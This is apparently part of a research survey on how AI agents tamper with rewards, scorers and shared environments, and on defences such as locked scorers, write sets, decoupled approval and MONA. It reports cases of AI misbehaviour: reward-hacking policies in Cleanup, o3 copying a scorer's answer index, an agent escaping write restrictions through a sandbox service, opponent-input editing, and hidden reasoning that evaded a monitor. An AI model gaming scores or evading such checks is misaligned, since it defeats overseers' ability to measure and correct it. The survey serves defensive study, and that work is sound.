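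B's incentive to lock the door depends on how the operator scores B. Let $x$ be the number of parcels B delivers in a shift when it locks the door. This number could be less than 4, because locking takes time, or more than 4, if B delivers parcels that A otherwise would have.

| How the operator scores B | Door open | Door locked | Locking pays if |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's own deliveries | 4 | $x$ | $x > 4$ |
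| B's deliveries minus A's | −2 | $x - 2$ | $x > 0$ |
| B's share of a pot of 10 credits | 4 | $10x/(x+2)$ | $x > 4/3$ |
| Both couriers' deliveries added together | 10 | $x + 2$ | $x > 8$ |

Under absolute scoring (the first row), B benefits from locking the door only if it can take over enough of A's parcels to make up for the lost time. If each courier has its own parcels, B gains nothing. Under relative scoring, B gains directly from A's losses. With the difference rule, B benefits even if locking the door reduces its own deliveries from 4 to 1, because its score rises from −2 to −1. The operator receives 3 parcels that day instead of 10. With the shared pot, B can lose 2 deliveries and still earn 5 credits instead of 4.

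An operator can therefore remove much of the incentive by scoring the couriers separately and giving them separate parcels, or by scoring their combined deliveries. But relative scores are common, and sometimes the purpose is to compare agents. In *FutureSim*'s multi-agent runs, an agent's peer score is its own forecasting score minus the average score of the other agents with a forecast on the same question. The agents cannot affect the events, which have already happened, but they can see the average of everyone's current forecasts, so B can influence A by changing its own forecast. If B scores 0.4 and A scores 0.6, B's peer score is −0.2. If B's forecast misleads A, A's score drops to 0.1, and B then returns to its original forecast, B's peer score becomes 0.3. B's own score would be worse on the days it held the misleading forecast. The agents in *FutureSim* may never have tried this.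 In a small test with copies of one model, DeepSeek v3.2, they were slightly more accurate together than alone.

### The Cleanup experiment

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) measures how much an agent can gain by changing a shared environment. It uses Cleanup, a game designed to study cooperation, in which agents move on a grid with an orchard and a river. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects, but apples grow back only while the river is clean enough, and waste keeps building up in it. An agent loses 1 point each time it fires a beam to remove waste, but the cleaning benefits everyone. An agent can also give up 1 point to fire a penalty beam, which takes 50 points from the target and removes it from play for 25 steps.

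In Gallego's set-up, a language model writes each agent's *policy*, a short Python program that chooses the agent's next action. At every step, the game passes the policy the environment object (the live data structure holding the whole state of the game), and the policy returns a number from 0 to 8, such as 0 for "forward". The model's instructions listed the parts of the object that a policy could read, but nothing stopped a policy from changing them. An automatic check rejected programs that used files, the network or certain dangerous functions, but it could not distinguish reading a value from overwriting it. A 50-step trial run caught crashes.

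In the main experiments, Gallego asked models to write policies that earned a high reward, and he found no evidence that they changed the environment. He separately asked Claude Opus 4.6 to study the environment and write policies that hacked the reward. Without further guidance, it wrote five policies that changed the environment, and all five passed the check and the trial run.

Each test had 10 agents and lasted 1,000 steps. One agent ran the hacking policy and the other nine played honestly. In one version, the nine were simple collectors that walked to the nearest apple and never cleaned the river. In the other, they ran an optimized policy that also cleaned it. The table gives the hacking agent's points.

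| What the policy did | With simple collectors | With optimized agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 17 | 104 |
| Moved its own agent straight onto apples | 34 | 1,000 |
| Put the other agents out of play | 103 | 103 |
| Removed the waste at every step | 765 | 765 |
| Created apples at every step | 999 | 999 |
| Combined attack | 1,000 | 1,000 |

An agent can collect at most one apple per step, so the maximum reward is 1,000. Among simple collectors, moving straight onto apples only doubled the reward, because the river was dirty and there were few apples. Among agents that cleaned the river, the same attack reached the maximum by relying on their cleaning, and earned almost 30 times as much as it did among the simple collectors.

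Disabling the other agents had the opposite pattern. It raised the reward from 17 to 103 among simple collectors, but lowered it from 104 to 103 among optimized agents, because it also removed the cleaners. Disabling the optimized agents therefore gained nothing under absolute scoring. It would probably have helped under relative scoring, since disabled agents collect no apples.

None of these policies, as Gallego describes them, needed to overwrite the reward. The game gave one point per apple throughout, so the attacks worked without breaking $W_i \cap E = \varnothing$. Forbidding more variables would not have been a good fix, because honest agents also change their own positions when they walk, the waste when they clean, the apples when they collect, and their rivals' time out of play when they fire the penalty beam. A write set that named these variables without limiting how an agent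 could change them would have allowed all five attacks. A policy should instead have an empty write set on the game's raw data. The environment should accept only the number of one of the nine actions, from 0 to 8, and make every change itself.

### Why the group figures improved

An operator with many agents may watch a few figures for the whole group instead of examining each agent. Gallego recorded several such figures, including efficiency $U$ and sustainability $S$:

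$$U = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i, \qquad S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar{t}_i$$

$H$ is the number of steps, $N$ the number of agents, and $R_i$ agent $i$'s total reward. $\bar{t}_i$ is the average step at which agent $i$ collected its rewards, so a high $S$ means there were still apples late in the game.

When all ten agents were simple collectors and nobody tampered, $U$ was 0.10 and $S$ was 16.4. They ate the first apples and then had almost nothing, because nobody cleaned the river. When one agent created apples at every step, $U$ rose to 5.99 and $S$ to 500.5. Honest policies from the language models averaged at most 2.75 for $U$ and 432.6 for $S$ in Cleanup.

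The results improved because every agent could collect the new apples. An efficiency of 5.99 over 1,000 steps means 5,990 points. The hacking agent earned 999 of them, so the other nine earned about 555 each, compared with roughly 10 each when nobody tampered. Sustainability rose because an agent that collects apples steadily from start to finish has an average collection time near step 500. Both figures were accurate, but neither showed that the apples had come from outside the rules of the game, so an operator who looked only at them would have judged this the best run of all.

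Gallego warns that a model searching for policies that score well on group metrics could find such a policy and treat it as legitimate. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), a later paper on the same kind of game, automates the search for a good way of generating policies, and one of its two objectives is the group's collective throughput. The generated policies again have access to the full state of the environment. If they could also alter it, the search would favour the policy that creates apples.

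A better alarm would compare the state immediately before and after each call to a policy. A policy should only return a number, so any difference indicates tampering, whether or not the group benefits.

### Read-only copies as a reply

Gallego lists read-only access, checks for altered state, and running policies in a separate process as standard remedies. He also sees a deeper conflict, because the access that makes good planning possible also makes exploitation possible. In Gathering, a simpler apple-collecting game, the best policies computed which agent could reach each square first and divided the orchard accordingly, which required the position of every agent and every wall. Gallego considers it an open problem to design an interface that allows such planning and resists hacking.

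For these games, the conflict looks smaller than Gallego suggests. Dividing up the orchard requires reading positions, while all five attacks required changing something. If the game gave each policy a copy of the state, the policy could plan exactly as before, and its changes would not affect the real game. The copy could be writable, so a policy could try out moves on it, see what happens, and discard it. Gallego formally defines a policy as a function from the state and the agent's number to an action, which requires no write access.

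The copy has to be a real one, because a read-only wrapper around the live object may leave a path back to the original. Python programs that share a process are also hard to keep apart, so running the policies in a separate process is safer but slower. *FutureSim* uses this general arrangement successfully on a slower timescale. Its agents cannot see the environment's code, and they work from a snapshot of the questions, which the environment refreshes every simulated day. In a faster environment, an old snapshot could mislead an honest agent. For example, agent A might plan a route through a door that agent B has locked since the copy was made.

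Copies also don't prevent harm that comes from reading. If B can see where A is heading, B can use only permitted moves to reach the doorway first and block it. Here Gallego's conflict is real, because B also needs A's position to stay out of A's way. The operator could hide A's position, but then two honest couriers would collide more often.

The reply is weakest for agents whose job is to change things. A coding agent cannot repair a program by returning a number from 0 to 8. It can work on a copy, but someone must eventually accept its changes into the real program, and some of the files it needs to edit may also control how the tests run. If the task is to repair the script that builds and tests the software, that script belongs in $W_i$ because the agent must edit it, and also in $E$ because the scoring depends on it. The operator can score the result with a separate script that the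 agent cannot change, but must then work out independently what a correct repair should do.

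## What the restrictions stop in tests, and what they cost

Researchers have tested several of these restrictions, mostly on single agents that write code. Their results show which kinds of cheating each restriction stops and how much time and money it requires.

### A locked scorer and hidden test data

Atinafu and Cohen gave agents three machine-learning tasks, which were predicting credit risk from a table, recognizing objects in small pictures, and judging whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion. In each episode, the agent starts with a fresh folder that holds a training script, a scoring script and the data. It proposes edits to the files, and a control program applies them, trains the model and scores it. The agent can cheat by editing the scoring script to report a better number, or by making the training script read the test data, which should be kept from the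 model until the end.

The experiment compared four regimes. In the open regime, the agent can cheat by editing the scoring script or by having its training script read the test data. When the scorer is locked, the agent can still edit the scoring script in its folder, but the score comes from a clean copy kept elsewhere. When access to the test data is denied, the training script gets an error if it tries to open them. The last regime combines both defences. A scripted attacker tried both kinds of cheating in 120 episodes per regime with each of two small language models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 (7 billion). Both models gave the same results.

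| Regime | Episodes with a falsified score | Episodes that trained on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Everything open | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Scorer locked | 0 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Test data denied | 120 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Both defences | 0 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

The zeros largely follow from how the defences work. With the scorer locked, the control program replaces the agent's reported number with the trusted one, so an edited script cannot change the score. The zeros confirm that the defences worked as built against this attacker, and repeating the same attack 120 times adds little to that. Neither defence helped with the problem the other was built to stop, which is a more useful finding and is what the distinction between separation and secrecy would suggest.

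One defence is a separate scorer, and the other limits what the training script can read. Neither is a write set, so the experiment provides no evidence about limiting what agents can change.

Atinafu and Cohen also ran two agent designs with a prompt that asked them only to improve the metric, not to cheat. Each design ran 40 times on each task, for a total of 240 episodes per regime and model. The agents tried to alter the scoring in half of the episodes and never read the test data during training. Their edits falsified the score when the scorer was open but had no effect when it was locked.

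The 50% rate may reflect which two designs Atinafu and Cohen chose to test. The designs ran equally often, so the rate would be 50% if one edited the scorer every time and the other never did. In that case, adding a third design that never edited the scorer would have lowered the rate to 33%. The paper doesn't give separate rates for the two designs, so this is only a possibility. Atinafu and Cohen also count any edit to the scoring script as an attempt, even a harmless one. But harmless edits can't explain the whole rate, because reported scores in the open regimes were often well above the trusted ones.

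### Which protections would have stopped real cheating

Zheng and colleagues collected 456 recorded runs from more than 31,000 public ones on three agent benchmarks, and three annotators reviewed each collected run. They found cheating in 314 of the runs and divided it into 419 exploit episodes across 178 task packages (a package is one task with its files, settings and tests). The 314 runs can't be used to estimate how often agents cheat, because the collection includes exploits that someone deliberately elicited.

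For every episode, Zheng and colleagues worked out whether each of six isolation mechanisms, used alone, would have made the agent's route impossible. They sorted the routes by the integrity conditions each route violated, from I1 (agents cannot see protected information) to I7 (what the scorer accepts is what the designer wanted). They credited a mechanism for a package on a condition only if it closed every recorded route that violated that condition.

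| Mechanism | Exposed packages it would have fixed |
|---|---|
| Running the scorer in a separate environment | 82–95% on each of I1 to I4 |
| Hiding the scorer's files until scoring starts | Most of what a separate scorer achieves on I1 |
| Making the task files read-only | About a third on I2 |
| Running the agent as a user without special privileges | About half on I1 and I2 |
| Restricting the agent's requests to the operating system | 2% |
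| Blocking outgoing network connections | 2% |

The separate scorer was the best of the six mechanisms. Only it removed any violations of I3 (only the declared submission enters the scoring), I4 (the score comes from the scorer's trusted output) and I6 (nothing leaks or carries over between runs). No mechanism removed any violations of I5 or I7, which depend on how the scorer interprets a result and not on who can reach it. Zheng and colleagues also tried resource limits and a fresh environment for every trial, but neither would have closed any of the recorded routes.

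Hiding files does well on I1 because most leaks of protected information came from files in the agent's own environment. But the operator has to know where all the answers are. Many coding benchmarks take an old version of a public project and ask the agent to fix a bug that the project's programmers later fixed. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that a badly prepared copy of the project can still contain its later history. An agent may then find the official fix even if the tests are well hidden.

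Of the six restrictions, read-only task files are the closest to a write set, and their result is disappointing. Agents still violated I2 (agents cannot control anything that belongs to the scoring) by altering other software the scorer relied on, writing through a service that was already running, or putting the harmful content into the submission itself. Protecting the task files only forbids writing to particular places. Permitting writes to only one or two folders should stop more of these routes, but it would not stop harmful submissions, and Zheng and colleagues did not measure it separately.

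The 2% for network blocking probably depends on the choice of benchmarks. Nearly all the recorded exploits used something on the same machine. If a task requires an agent to search the web, copied answers are more likely to come from the web, and blocking the network would also prevent honest work.

These percentages are counterfactual, because Zheng and colleagues did not install the mechanisms and run the agents again. A figure of 90% would mean a mechanism closes every known route of that kind in nine out of ten exposed packages, not that cheating would fall by 90%. An agent that finds one route closed may look for another. It often has time to do so, since the median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run, usually after legitimate work.

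### Hardening an environment while agents work in it

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) ran agents again after changing their environment. The benchmark has four families of tasks: building a data pipeline, tracing a fault through server logs, speeding up a program, and reconstructing a dataset from fragments. Each family has six steps, which agents can do separately or in a chain where later steps need the results of earlier ones. All of the tasks can be solved honestly, but they also have shortcuts.

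In one task, the agent has to search a 50-megabyte log for the IDs of certain requests, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 instead listed the files in the task folder, found an index prepared for the scorer, and copied the answers from it in two calls. Among the 13 models in the main comparison, the share of runs with such exploits ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

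Thaman tested four defences, separately and together. *Hardened boundaries* put the scorer outside the sandbox, protect its files and make it reject malformed output. *Reduced file access* makes the task folder read-only, removes files the task does not require, and lets the agent write only in an output folder and a scratch folder. *Step verification* checks that the agent did the intermediate work, for instance by recalculating its results. *Randomized outputs* change file names or add a code that must reappear in later files, so the agent cannot easily fake an earlier step.

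| Defence | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomized outputs | 5.2% |
| Step verification | 4.4% |
| Reduced file access | 4.1% |
| Hardened boundaries | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Hardened boundaries and reduced file access had the largest individual effects, and they correspond roughly to the two restrictions of mechanism sandboxing. But reduced file access limits what the agent can read as well as what it can write, so the 4.1% does not show how much the write set contributed. The four separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, while all four defences together achieved 5.7, so some of the defences must stop some of the same exploits. In Atinafu and Cohen's experiment, by contrast, the two defences did not overlap, probably because each scripted attack had a single fixed target.

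The agents completed 83.2% of tasks without the defences and 82.8% with all of them, a difference well within what chance could produce. This is encouraging because a run that copies the right answer counts as both a success and an exploit, so closing such shortcuts could have reduced the success rate by several points if the agents had needed them. Some other exploits, such as inventing test results for a model the agent never trained, would have failed Thaman's hidden checks anyway.

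The drop to 0.8% is uncertain for two reasons. First, Thaman detected exploits by applying fixed rules to agent logs, and these rules can miss tricks that nobody anticipated. A manual review of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs found three false alarms and no missed exploits, but if the defences pushed some agents towards unfamiliar tricks, the measured rate would be too low. Second, Thaman describes the starting figure of 6.5% as an average over all models and tasks, but the plain average of the 13 rates in the main comparison is about 4.6%, and Thaman does not explain the difference.

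The results also depend on how hard the tasks are. Thaman made harder versions that kept the same shortcuts but took more work to solve honestly, raising the median number of tool calls in an honest solution from 12 to 23. The exploit rate rose for every model, including from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The hardening figures are averages, so they do not show whether the defences work as well when tasks are hard to solve honestly.

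### Time, money and honest work

Atinafu and Cohen measured how much longer an episode takes with the defences in place. With an inactive agent that edits nothing, using both defences increased the median time by about 2%. With active agents, the regimes that lock the scorer added 25–31%, while denying agents the test data without locking the scorer added only a few percent. They attribute the larger increase to active agents triggering more rounds of scoring, each of which requires its own trusted calculation.

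The 25–31% figure is therefore a better guide than the 2% to how much time the protections add for an honest agent, which also edits files and asks for scores. But it comes from small models on short tasks. If an agent works for hours and the scorer runs once at the end, the extra time should be a much smaller share of the total. An operator could also save time by scoring less often, though the agents would then get less feedback.

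BenchShield can check a run's recorded events afterwards in under two minutes without using a language model. The full check, in which language models also judge whether the agent's work was legitimate, adds $5–10 per run. In a test on 144 runs, the full system gave no verdict on 18. It also wrongly flagged 3 of the 50 honest runs on tasks that had an exploitable weakness. An operator who rejects every flagged run would therefore lose some good work.

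Hiding the scorer's data makes copying harder, but it may also lead agents to try other kinds of cheating more often. In Thaman's chained tasks, exploit rates rose sharply once chains reached five steps. Agents can check their own results in the first four steps, but the scorer judges the fifth against data or conditions they cannot see. Thaman suggests that shortcuts become more tempting when an agent cannot tell whether its honest work is good enough. The fifth steps also differ from the earlier ones in other ways, so this explanation needs a direct test.

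Restrictions can also interfere with the task itself. In one run that Zheng and colleagues describe, an agent had to find a good arrangement of city districts for the game *Civilization VI* and save it in an output folder. The agent ran as a user without special privileges, the folder with the reference solution was locked, and only the administrator could write to the output folder. These permissions seem to have stopped the agent from submitting even an honest answer.

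The agent tried to write to the locked output folder and failed. It then explored the sandbox and found the service that manages the container, which accepted commands from inside the container without a password. After testing the service with a harmless file, the agent used it to place its answer in the output folder with administrator rights. The scorer later rejected the file, so the agent got no credit, but it had bypassed its write restrictions. The service it used belonged to the sandbox provider and appeared in none of the task's files. Every benchmark with the same sandbox configuration has the same weakness, whatever permissions its designers listed.

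### Agents that adapt

The *Civilization VI* run shows an agent reacting to a defence, which a test with a fixed attack cannot show. Atinafu and Cohen's scripted attacker would have stopped at the locked folder because its script contained no other plan. Zheng and colleagues' counterfactual method has a similar limit, since a recorded agent cannot react to a defence that was absent when it ran. Thaman's agents could react, but only within a run of at most 15 minutes, and each run started afresh.

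None of these experiments trained an agent against the defences. An operator who uses scores as a training signal gives the agent many chances to find a remaining gap and rewards it for using one. Even an exploit that appears in one run in a thousand can become common if training keeps reinforcing it, so the 0.8% measured in the hardened environment does not predict the rate after further training. Thaman expects the benefits of hardening to shrink as models improve unless evaluators keep improving the defences.

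The rates from these tests could also be too high or too low for current agents. TinyLlama and Qwen1.5 are far weaker than current systems, and the 13 models in Thaman's comparison do not include newer ones such as Claude Opus 5. A stronger model may be better at finding gaps, but it may also need them less often because it can do the work honestly. The finding that locking the scorer does not protect the test data is more likely to hold for current agents, because it depends on how the defences work and not on the model.

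### Tests with several agents

No published test appears to compare a group of agents with and without either restriction. Thaman's set-up had no coordination between agents, and the Cleanup experiment had ten agents but no condition that protected the game's state. The closest evidence is in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, for which Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted openings for cheating in text-based games and recorded which models used them.

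In eight of the games, two players compete. Each model had access to a small simulated file system with two planted files. One contained both players' instructions, so a player could read what the opponent had been told. Anything a player wrote in the other file was added to the opponent's input on every turn. Roth and colleagues tested 12 models in sequences of three games, and the players remembered earlier games. On average, the models read the opponent's instructions in 17.5% of sequences and edited its input in 3.8%.

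GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60% of its sequences, while five models never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro edited the opponent's input in 31.4% of its sequences. Seven models never did, and the average without Gemini is about 1.3%. Describing the opponent as weak or very capable made little difference, much less than the choice of model.

As with the locked door, a separate scorer would not have helped the opponent, because neither planted file belongs to the scorer. Editing the opponent's input is like B rewriting A's route instructions in the warehouse. To prevent this, the operator has to leave A's instructions out of $W_B$. Keeping them secret from B also requires limiting what B can read.

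Roth and colleagues left both files editable in every game, so their figures show how often models use that access but not what happens when it is removed. They also tested written prohibitions in single-player games with five models. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it for every model, but some hacking remained. A comparable test of write sets would run the same two-player games with the second file locked, and record whether the editing stops and whether the players find another way to influence each other.

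## Blocking tampering compared with removing the reason for it

Locking the second file in those two-player games would close one route to the opponent's input, but a player that scores higher when its opponent is misled would still benefit from finding another route. A different approach leaves the routes open and changes what the agent optimizes, so that it no longer benefits from tampering.

In the warehouse, B cannot tamper with the ledger if none of its actions reaches it. Even if B can reach the ledger, it gains nothing by tampering when false entries do not count towards whatever its training or planning maximizes. Researchers say that an agent has an incentive for something if it helps increase the agent's objective.

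### Drawing an incentive

A *causal influence diagram* shows which incentives an objective can create. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for facts about the world, and diamonds for the quantities the agent maximizes. A solid arrow means one thing affects another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

The original warehouse needs four nodes. B's action is a square. The state of the warehouse (where the parcels are) is a circle, as are the *reward parameters*, which are the settings that determine how the state is scored, such as the price per parcel. B's reward is a diamond. Two paths lead from the square to the diamond:

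$$\text{action} \to \text{state} \to \text{reward}$$

$$\text{action} \to \text{reward parameters} \to \text{reward}$$

B follows the first path when it delivers parcels and the second when it raises its own price. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent may have an incentive to tamper with a variable on such a path, unless every route from the variable to the reward runs through the agent's own later actions. In that case, the agent benefits only from making the variable more informative. B's map of the warehouse is an example, because a false map would send B the wrong way.

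A path from a variable to the reward shows that an agent may have an incentive to tamper with that variable, but does not prove that it does. If B already earned the maximum whatever it did, it would gain nothing by changing the price. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) proves the exact relationship for a single decision. The first step is to delete the dotted arrows for information that cannot improve the decision. If no path then leads from a variable to the reward, the agent has no incentive to control that variable, whatever the probabilities and rewards are. If a path remains, the incentive exists for at least some probabilities and rewards.

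A write set cuts the first arrow of the tampering path, from the action to the reward parameters. Removing the incentive cuts the second, from the reward parameters to the reward. The choice matters when the designer has overlooked a way to change the parameters, such as a forgotten maintenance port. Such a port adds another arrow into the reward parameters, which defeats the write set, but this makes no difference if no arrow leads from the parameters to what B maximizes.

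### Diamonds, rocks and two switches

Everitt and colleagues demonstrate the second kind of cut in a small gridworld. An agent pushes objects around a grid containing one diamond, three rocks and a goal area. At each step its reward is

$$R = \theta_D \cdot (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta_R \cdot (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

At the start, $\theta_D = 1$ and $\theta_R = -1$, because the user wants diamonds and dislikes rocks. But each parameter has a square on the grid, and its value flips between $-1$ and $+1$ when the agent stands there. The agent can therefore step on the square for $\theta_R$ and then earn points for rocks.

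A standard agent scores each future state with the parameters that will be in force at that time. The alternative is to score every future state with the parameters in force now. If $t$ is the present step and $k$ runs over the future steps, the two agents maximize

$$\text{standard:} \; \sum_{k} R(s_k; \theta_k) \qquad\qquad \text{current reward function:} \; \sum_{k} R(s_k; \theta_t)$$

Consider two plans, and count only the reward at the final step.

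| Plan | Standard agent's estimate | Estimate by the current reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Flip the rock switch, then bring the diamond and a rock | 2 | 0 |

The standard agent flips the switch. The other agent can flip it just as easily, but its current parameters still give the rock a value of $-1$, so it brings only the diamond. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 design for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

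The agent must be able to find out how a state would score without entering it. Planning ahead is not enough, because many planning agents learn to predict rewards from the rewards they have received. Such an agent may step on the rock switch by accident a few times, learn that rocks now give reward, and plan to step on it again.

The designer also has to decide whether the agent should consider how new parameters would change its later behaviour. If it does, it will protect its parameters, even from a user who wants to correct a mistake in them, because a future self that collects rocks would spoil its present plans. If it doesn't, the user can change the parameters freely, but the agent will walk over any switch on its shortest route because it has nothing to gain or lose by flipping it. A write set that excludes the switches would prevent this accident, so the two approaches are useful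 together even in this small world.

### Feedback and inputs

Many systems train the reward function on people's feedback, so an agent could tamper with that feedback as well as with the function itself or its inputs. Everitt and colleagues propose a different remedy for each of the three.

| What the agent tampers with | Example in the gridworld | Remedy | What the remedy needs |
|---|---|---|---|
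| The reward function | Flipping the rock switch | Judge future states by the current reward function | A reward function the agent can consult |
| Human feedback | Asking a "fool" who approves of anything | Stop the agent from gaining by steering what it is told | Depends on the method, as described below |
| Inputs to the reward function | Putting pictures of diamonds in front of the camera | Base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world | A way to identify the right beliefs |

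In a worked example of the feedback case, the user wants diamonds, and an expert has already told the agent so. The agent has two actions. It can try twice for a diamond, with a 25% chance each time, for an expected reward of 0.5. Or it can ask the fool, who always answers "rock", and then pick up a rock, which always succeeds. The standard agent prefers this second plan because it expects a reward of 1. An agent that keeps judging by the expert's feedback expects 0 from that plan, so it tries for diamonds.

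Here the agent must ignore how new feedback will change its later behaviour. An agent that considers this tries to keep its present reward function, so it avoids the expert as well as the fool.

Everitt and colleagues describe two further ways of handling feedback. One agent treats each answer as evidence about what the user wants. It knows that the fool says "rock" whatever the truth is, so it learns nothing by asking him. A second agent works out what feedback it would have received under a policy known to be safe, and judges its plans by that feedback. If the safe policy stays in the left half of the grid, where only the expert stands, the fool's answer never counts. Both agents benefit from keeping the user able to give honest feedback. But the first agent relies on the designer to specify how reliable each source is, because it never observes the user's true preferences and so cannot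 learn this from experience. If the designer makes the fool as credible as the expert, the agent may average their answers.

In the warehouse, the remedy for inputs would mean paying B according to its own beliefs about who brought each parcel. After relabelling 3 of A's parcels, B still believes that A brought them, so the new labels would earn it nothing. To pay B this way, the operator would have to find the part of B's model of the warehouse that records who really brought each parcel. That part may be unreadable, may change as B learns, and may be mixed up with what B knows about the labels.

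None of this fixes a poor scoring rule. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function will still exploit mistakes in that function, as the boat that went round in circles did.

### Feedback that passes through the world

Most training environments for reinforcement learning (training by reward) have a built-in reward channel that the agent cannot influence. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) argues that this assumption hides the problem of tampering, because outside a simulator the reward has to come from a person, a sensor or a computer in the same world as the agent. For example, a personal assistant trained on its user's satisfaction could steer the user towards addictive games, which make the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy.

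REALab is a three-dimensional simulated world without a protected reward channel. It stores each piece of feedback in a *register*, usually a pair of blocks whose distance apart encodes a number. The agent learns from this number, and only the experimenters see the true score. The agent can push or carry the blocks. Moving one of them corrupts a single reading, while moving the other corrupts all later ones.

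Kumar and colleagues accept that isolation keeps many current training set-ups secure, for instance when a robot works in a separate area from the machines that calculate its reward. Isolation is harder when the task involves the source of the feedback, as it does for an agent that has to talk to its supervisor but not for one that moves boxes. It is also harder when an agent gives instructions to other programs, because a single instruction can set off a long sequence that ends in tampering.

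Training only on data collected beforehand also protects the feedback, because the agent has not yet acted when people provide it. But Kumar and colleagues expect real systems to alternate between collecting data and learning from it, so the agent's actions could influence the next round.

### Decoupled approval

One approach is to accept that the agent can corrupt its feedback and design the training so that corruption does not favour the action that caused it. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the agent chooses two actions independently at each step. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other. Training then uses the rating to make the rated action more or less likely, and does not use the action the agent carried out.

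Suppose B delivers a parcel half the time and edits the rating program the other half. The supervisor rates delivering at 1 and editing at 0, and an edit adds 10 to the next rating. If B receives a rating for the action it takes, delivering gets 1 and editing gets 10, so B learns to edit. With decoupling, an edit happens half the time whichever action the supervisor is asked to rate. Each rating therefore rises by 5 on average, to 6 for delivering and 5 for editing, so B learns to deliver.

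The general argument is equally short. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the true rating of the queried action $k$ in state $s$, and let $c_{s'}$ be the amount that tampering adds in the next state $s'$. The agent receives

$$\tilde{d} = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$$

The next state depends on the action the agent took, which it chose independently of $k$. The added amount is therefore the same on average for every question, and it cancels when training compares actions. Uesato and colleagues prove that, for one common training method, the average update is exactly what it would be without tampering.

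The proof requires tampering to add the same amount to every rating. If B's edit instead added 10 only to ratings of editing, the average rating would be 1 for delivering and 5 for editing, so B would learn to edit. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption fall outside their assumption. Some assumption about corruption is necessary, because an agent that always overwrites its ratings with the same number learns nothing from them.

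The experiments tested the method in REALab, where the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each and can unlock a door to a large apple worth 10 points, which ends the episode. An episode counted as tampering if the number in a register was ever off by more than 10. The approval agents used one of two standard training methods: Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is, or policy gradients, which directly make well-rated actions more likely.

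| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a protected reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard, with registers | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with registers and a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradients) | 18% | 13.4 |
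| Decoupled approval (policy gradients) | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent with a protected channel had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate probably came from accidental bumps. The best decoupled agent tampered no more often.

Much of the improvement came from approval feedback rather than decoupling. All the approval agents maximize only the rating of their next action, and the supervisor's rating already accounts for that action's later consequences. The agents therefore have no incentive to walk across the room to a register. Without decoupling, the approval agent collected apples as intended and tampered only when its route happened to bring it to the blocks. Decoupling removed most of this opportunistic tampering.

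The detector experiment shows what can happen when an agent is trained against a defence. The tests on coding agents did not examine this. The detector was a neural network that lowered the reward for suspicious behaviour and ended the episode if it was more than 50% sure of tampering. It caught all tampering by a standard agent that it had not seen before. But an agent trained against it eventually learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without setting it off in 46% of episodes.

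The ratings in these experiments were unusually good because they came from a network that had learned the task with a protected reward channel. Someone therefore had to solve the problem of secure feedback to train that network. A human supervisor would know less than the network about which actions lead to high scores.

### Looking one step ahead

Maximizing only the next rating has since become a method for language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, aim it at cheating that takes several steps, where an early step earns little by itself but makes a later one pay. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains each action $a$ in state $s$ only on

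$$r^{I}(s, a) + r^{A}(s, a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add the rewards that actually follow.

In one experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It received a reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well. Suppose easy and thorough tests each earn 1 point, and the program then earns 1 point on the easy tests but only 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the points from both steps, so it favours easy tests by 2 to 1.6. With MONA, the program's points do not count towards the choice of tests. If the overseer gives thorough tests an extra 0.5 for being useful, they win by 1.5 to 1.

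Ordinary training produced tests that all had the same correct output, so a trivial program could pass them. The MONA model scored lower on the measured reward but did much better on separate high-quality tests. A write set could not have solved this problem, because the task was to write part of the scorer. The same difficulty arises with the agent that has to repair the testing script.

In the second experiment, a model reviewed loan applications while a monitor checked its notes for references to the applicant's nationality. The ordinary model learned to record the nationality in a hidden form and use it in its final decision. In the third, a small agent in a gridworld could obstruct the camera watching it and then score twice with its blocks. MONA prevented the cheating in each setting, although the overseer had no better way of detecting it.

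The overseer must rate actions by what it expects to happen, before seeing the outcome. If the overseer in the example above rated the tests after seeing how well the program scored, the agent would be rewarded for writing easy tests after all. Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step cheating can return when approval depends on outcomes.

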